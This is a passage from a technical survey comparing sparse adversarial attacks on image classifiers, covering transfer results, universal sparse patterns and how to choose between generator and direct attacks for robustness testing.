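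Some direct attacks combine sparsity or masks with better transfer. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation* (2024) uses a mask to find vulnerable regions of an image, together with momentum, image enhancement and several source models, but limiting an attack to regions doesn't set the number of changed pixels. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2025) targets the pixel count by reformulating the ℓ0 problem so that an optimiser can handle it directly, and claims better speed and transfer than earlier sparse attacks. Song and Jung don't include either method in their comparison.

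Zhong and Liu tested how well Sparse-PGD transfers on CIFAR-10, using 20 changed pixels and larger steps than usual. The unprojected version succeeded on 40% of images when transferred from VGG-11 to ResNet-18 and on 57% from ResNet-18 to VGG-11, compared with 28% and 37% for Sparse-RS. Sparse direct attacks can therefore transfer fairly well between small networks. A fair comparison with generators on ImageNet would add momentum, input transformations and several source models to Sparse-PGD, and train the generators against the same models.

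An attack can also fix which pixels change without optimising each image. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* computes one sparse pattern for all images by searching for a small set of input changes that has a large effect on one of the model's hidden layers. Fitted on 256 images, the pattern changes 5% of the pixels and fools the model on more than half of the ImageNet images tested. Adding a stored pattern to a new image takes almost no time, but the pattern can't adapt to what the image shows.

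### Choosing an attack for a robustness test

Direct attacks are better for measuring the robustness of a model that the tester can access. A tester using only TSAA would conclude that Inception-v3 withstands sparse attacks on 39% of images, even though GreedyFool can fool it on all of them by changing fewer pixels. Direct attacks also suit adversarial training, because the model keeps changing and a generator trained against an earlier version may stop working.

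Generators are more useful for testing unseen models on large numbers of images, as long as it is enough to control the average density of changed pixels. If every image must stay within the pixel budget, the generators without feedback perform worse than PGD0 and the better version of sPGD. For targeted attacks on unseen models, a low success rate is weak evidence of robustness, because sparse attacks of both kinds usually fail in that setting.

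A tester who already has a generator can run it first and use a direct attack only on the images where it fails. With ResNet-50 as the source and changes of up to 255 levels, TSAA fooled the model on 79% of images, and GreedyFool took 6.74 seconds per image at its default settings. Running GreedyFool on only the remaining 21% would cut the average time to about 1.4 seconds per image. The saving would probably be smaller, because the remaining images are likely to be harder to attack and some of TSAA's perturbations may exceed the pixel budget.
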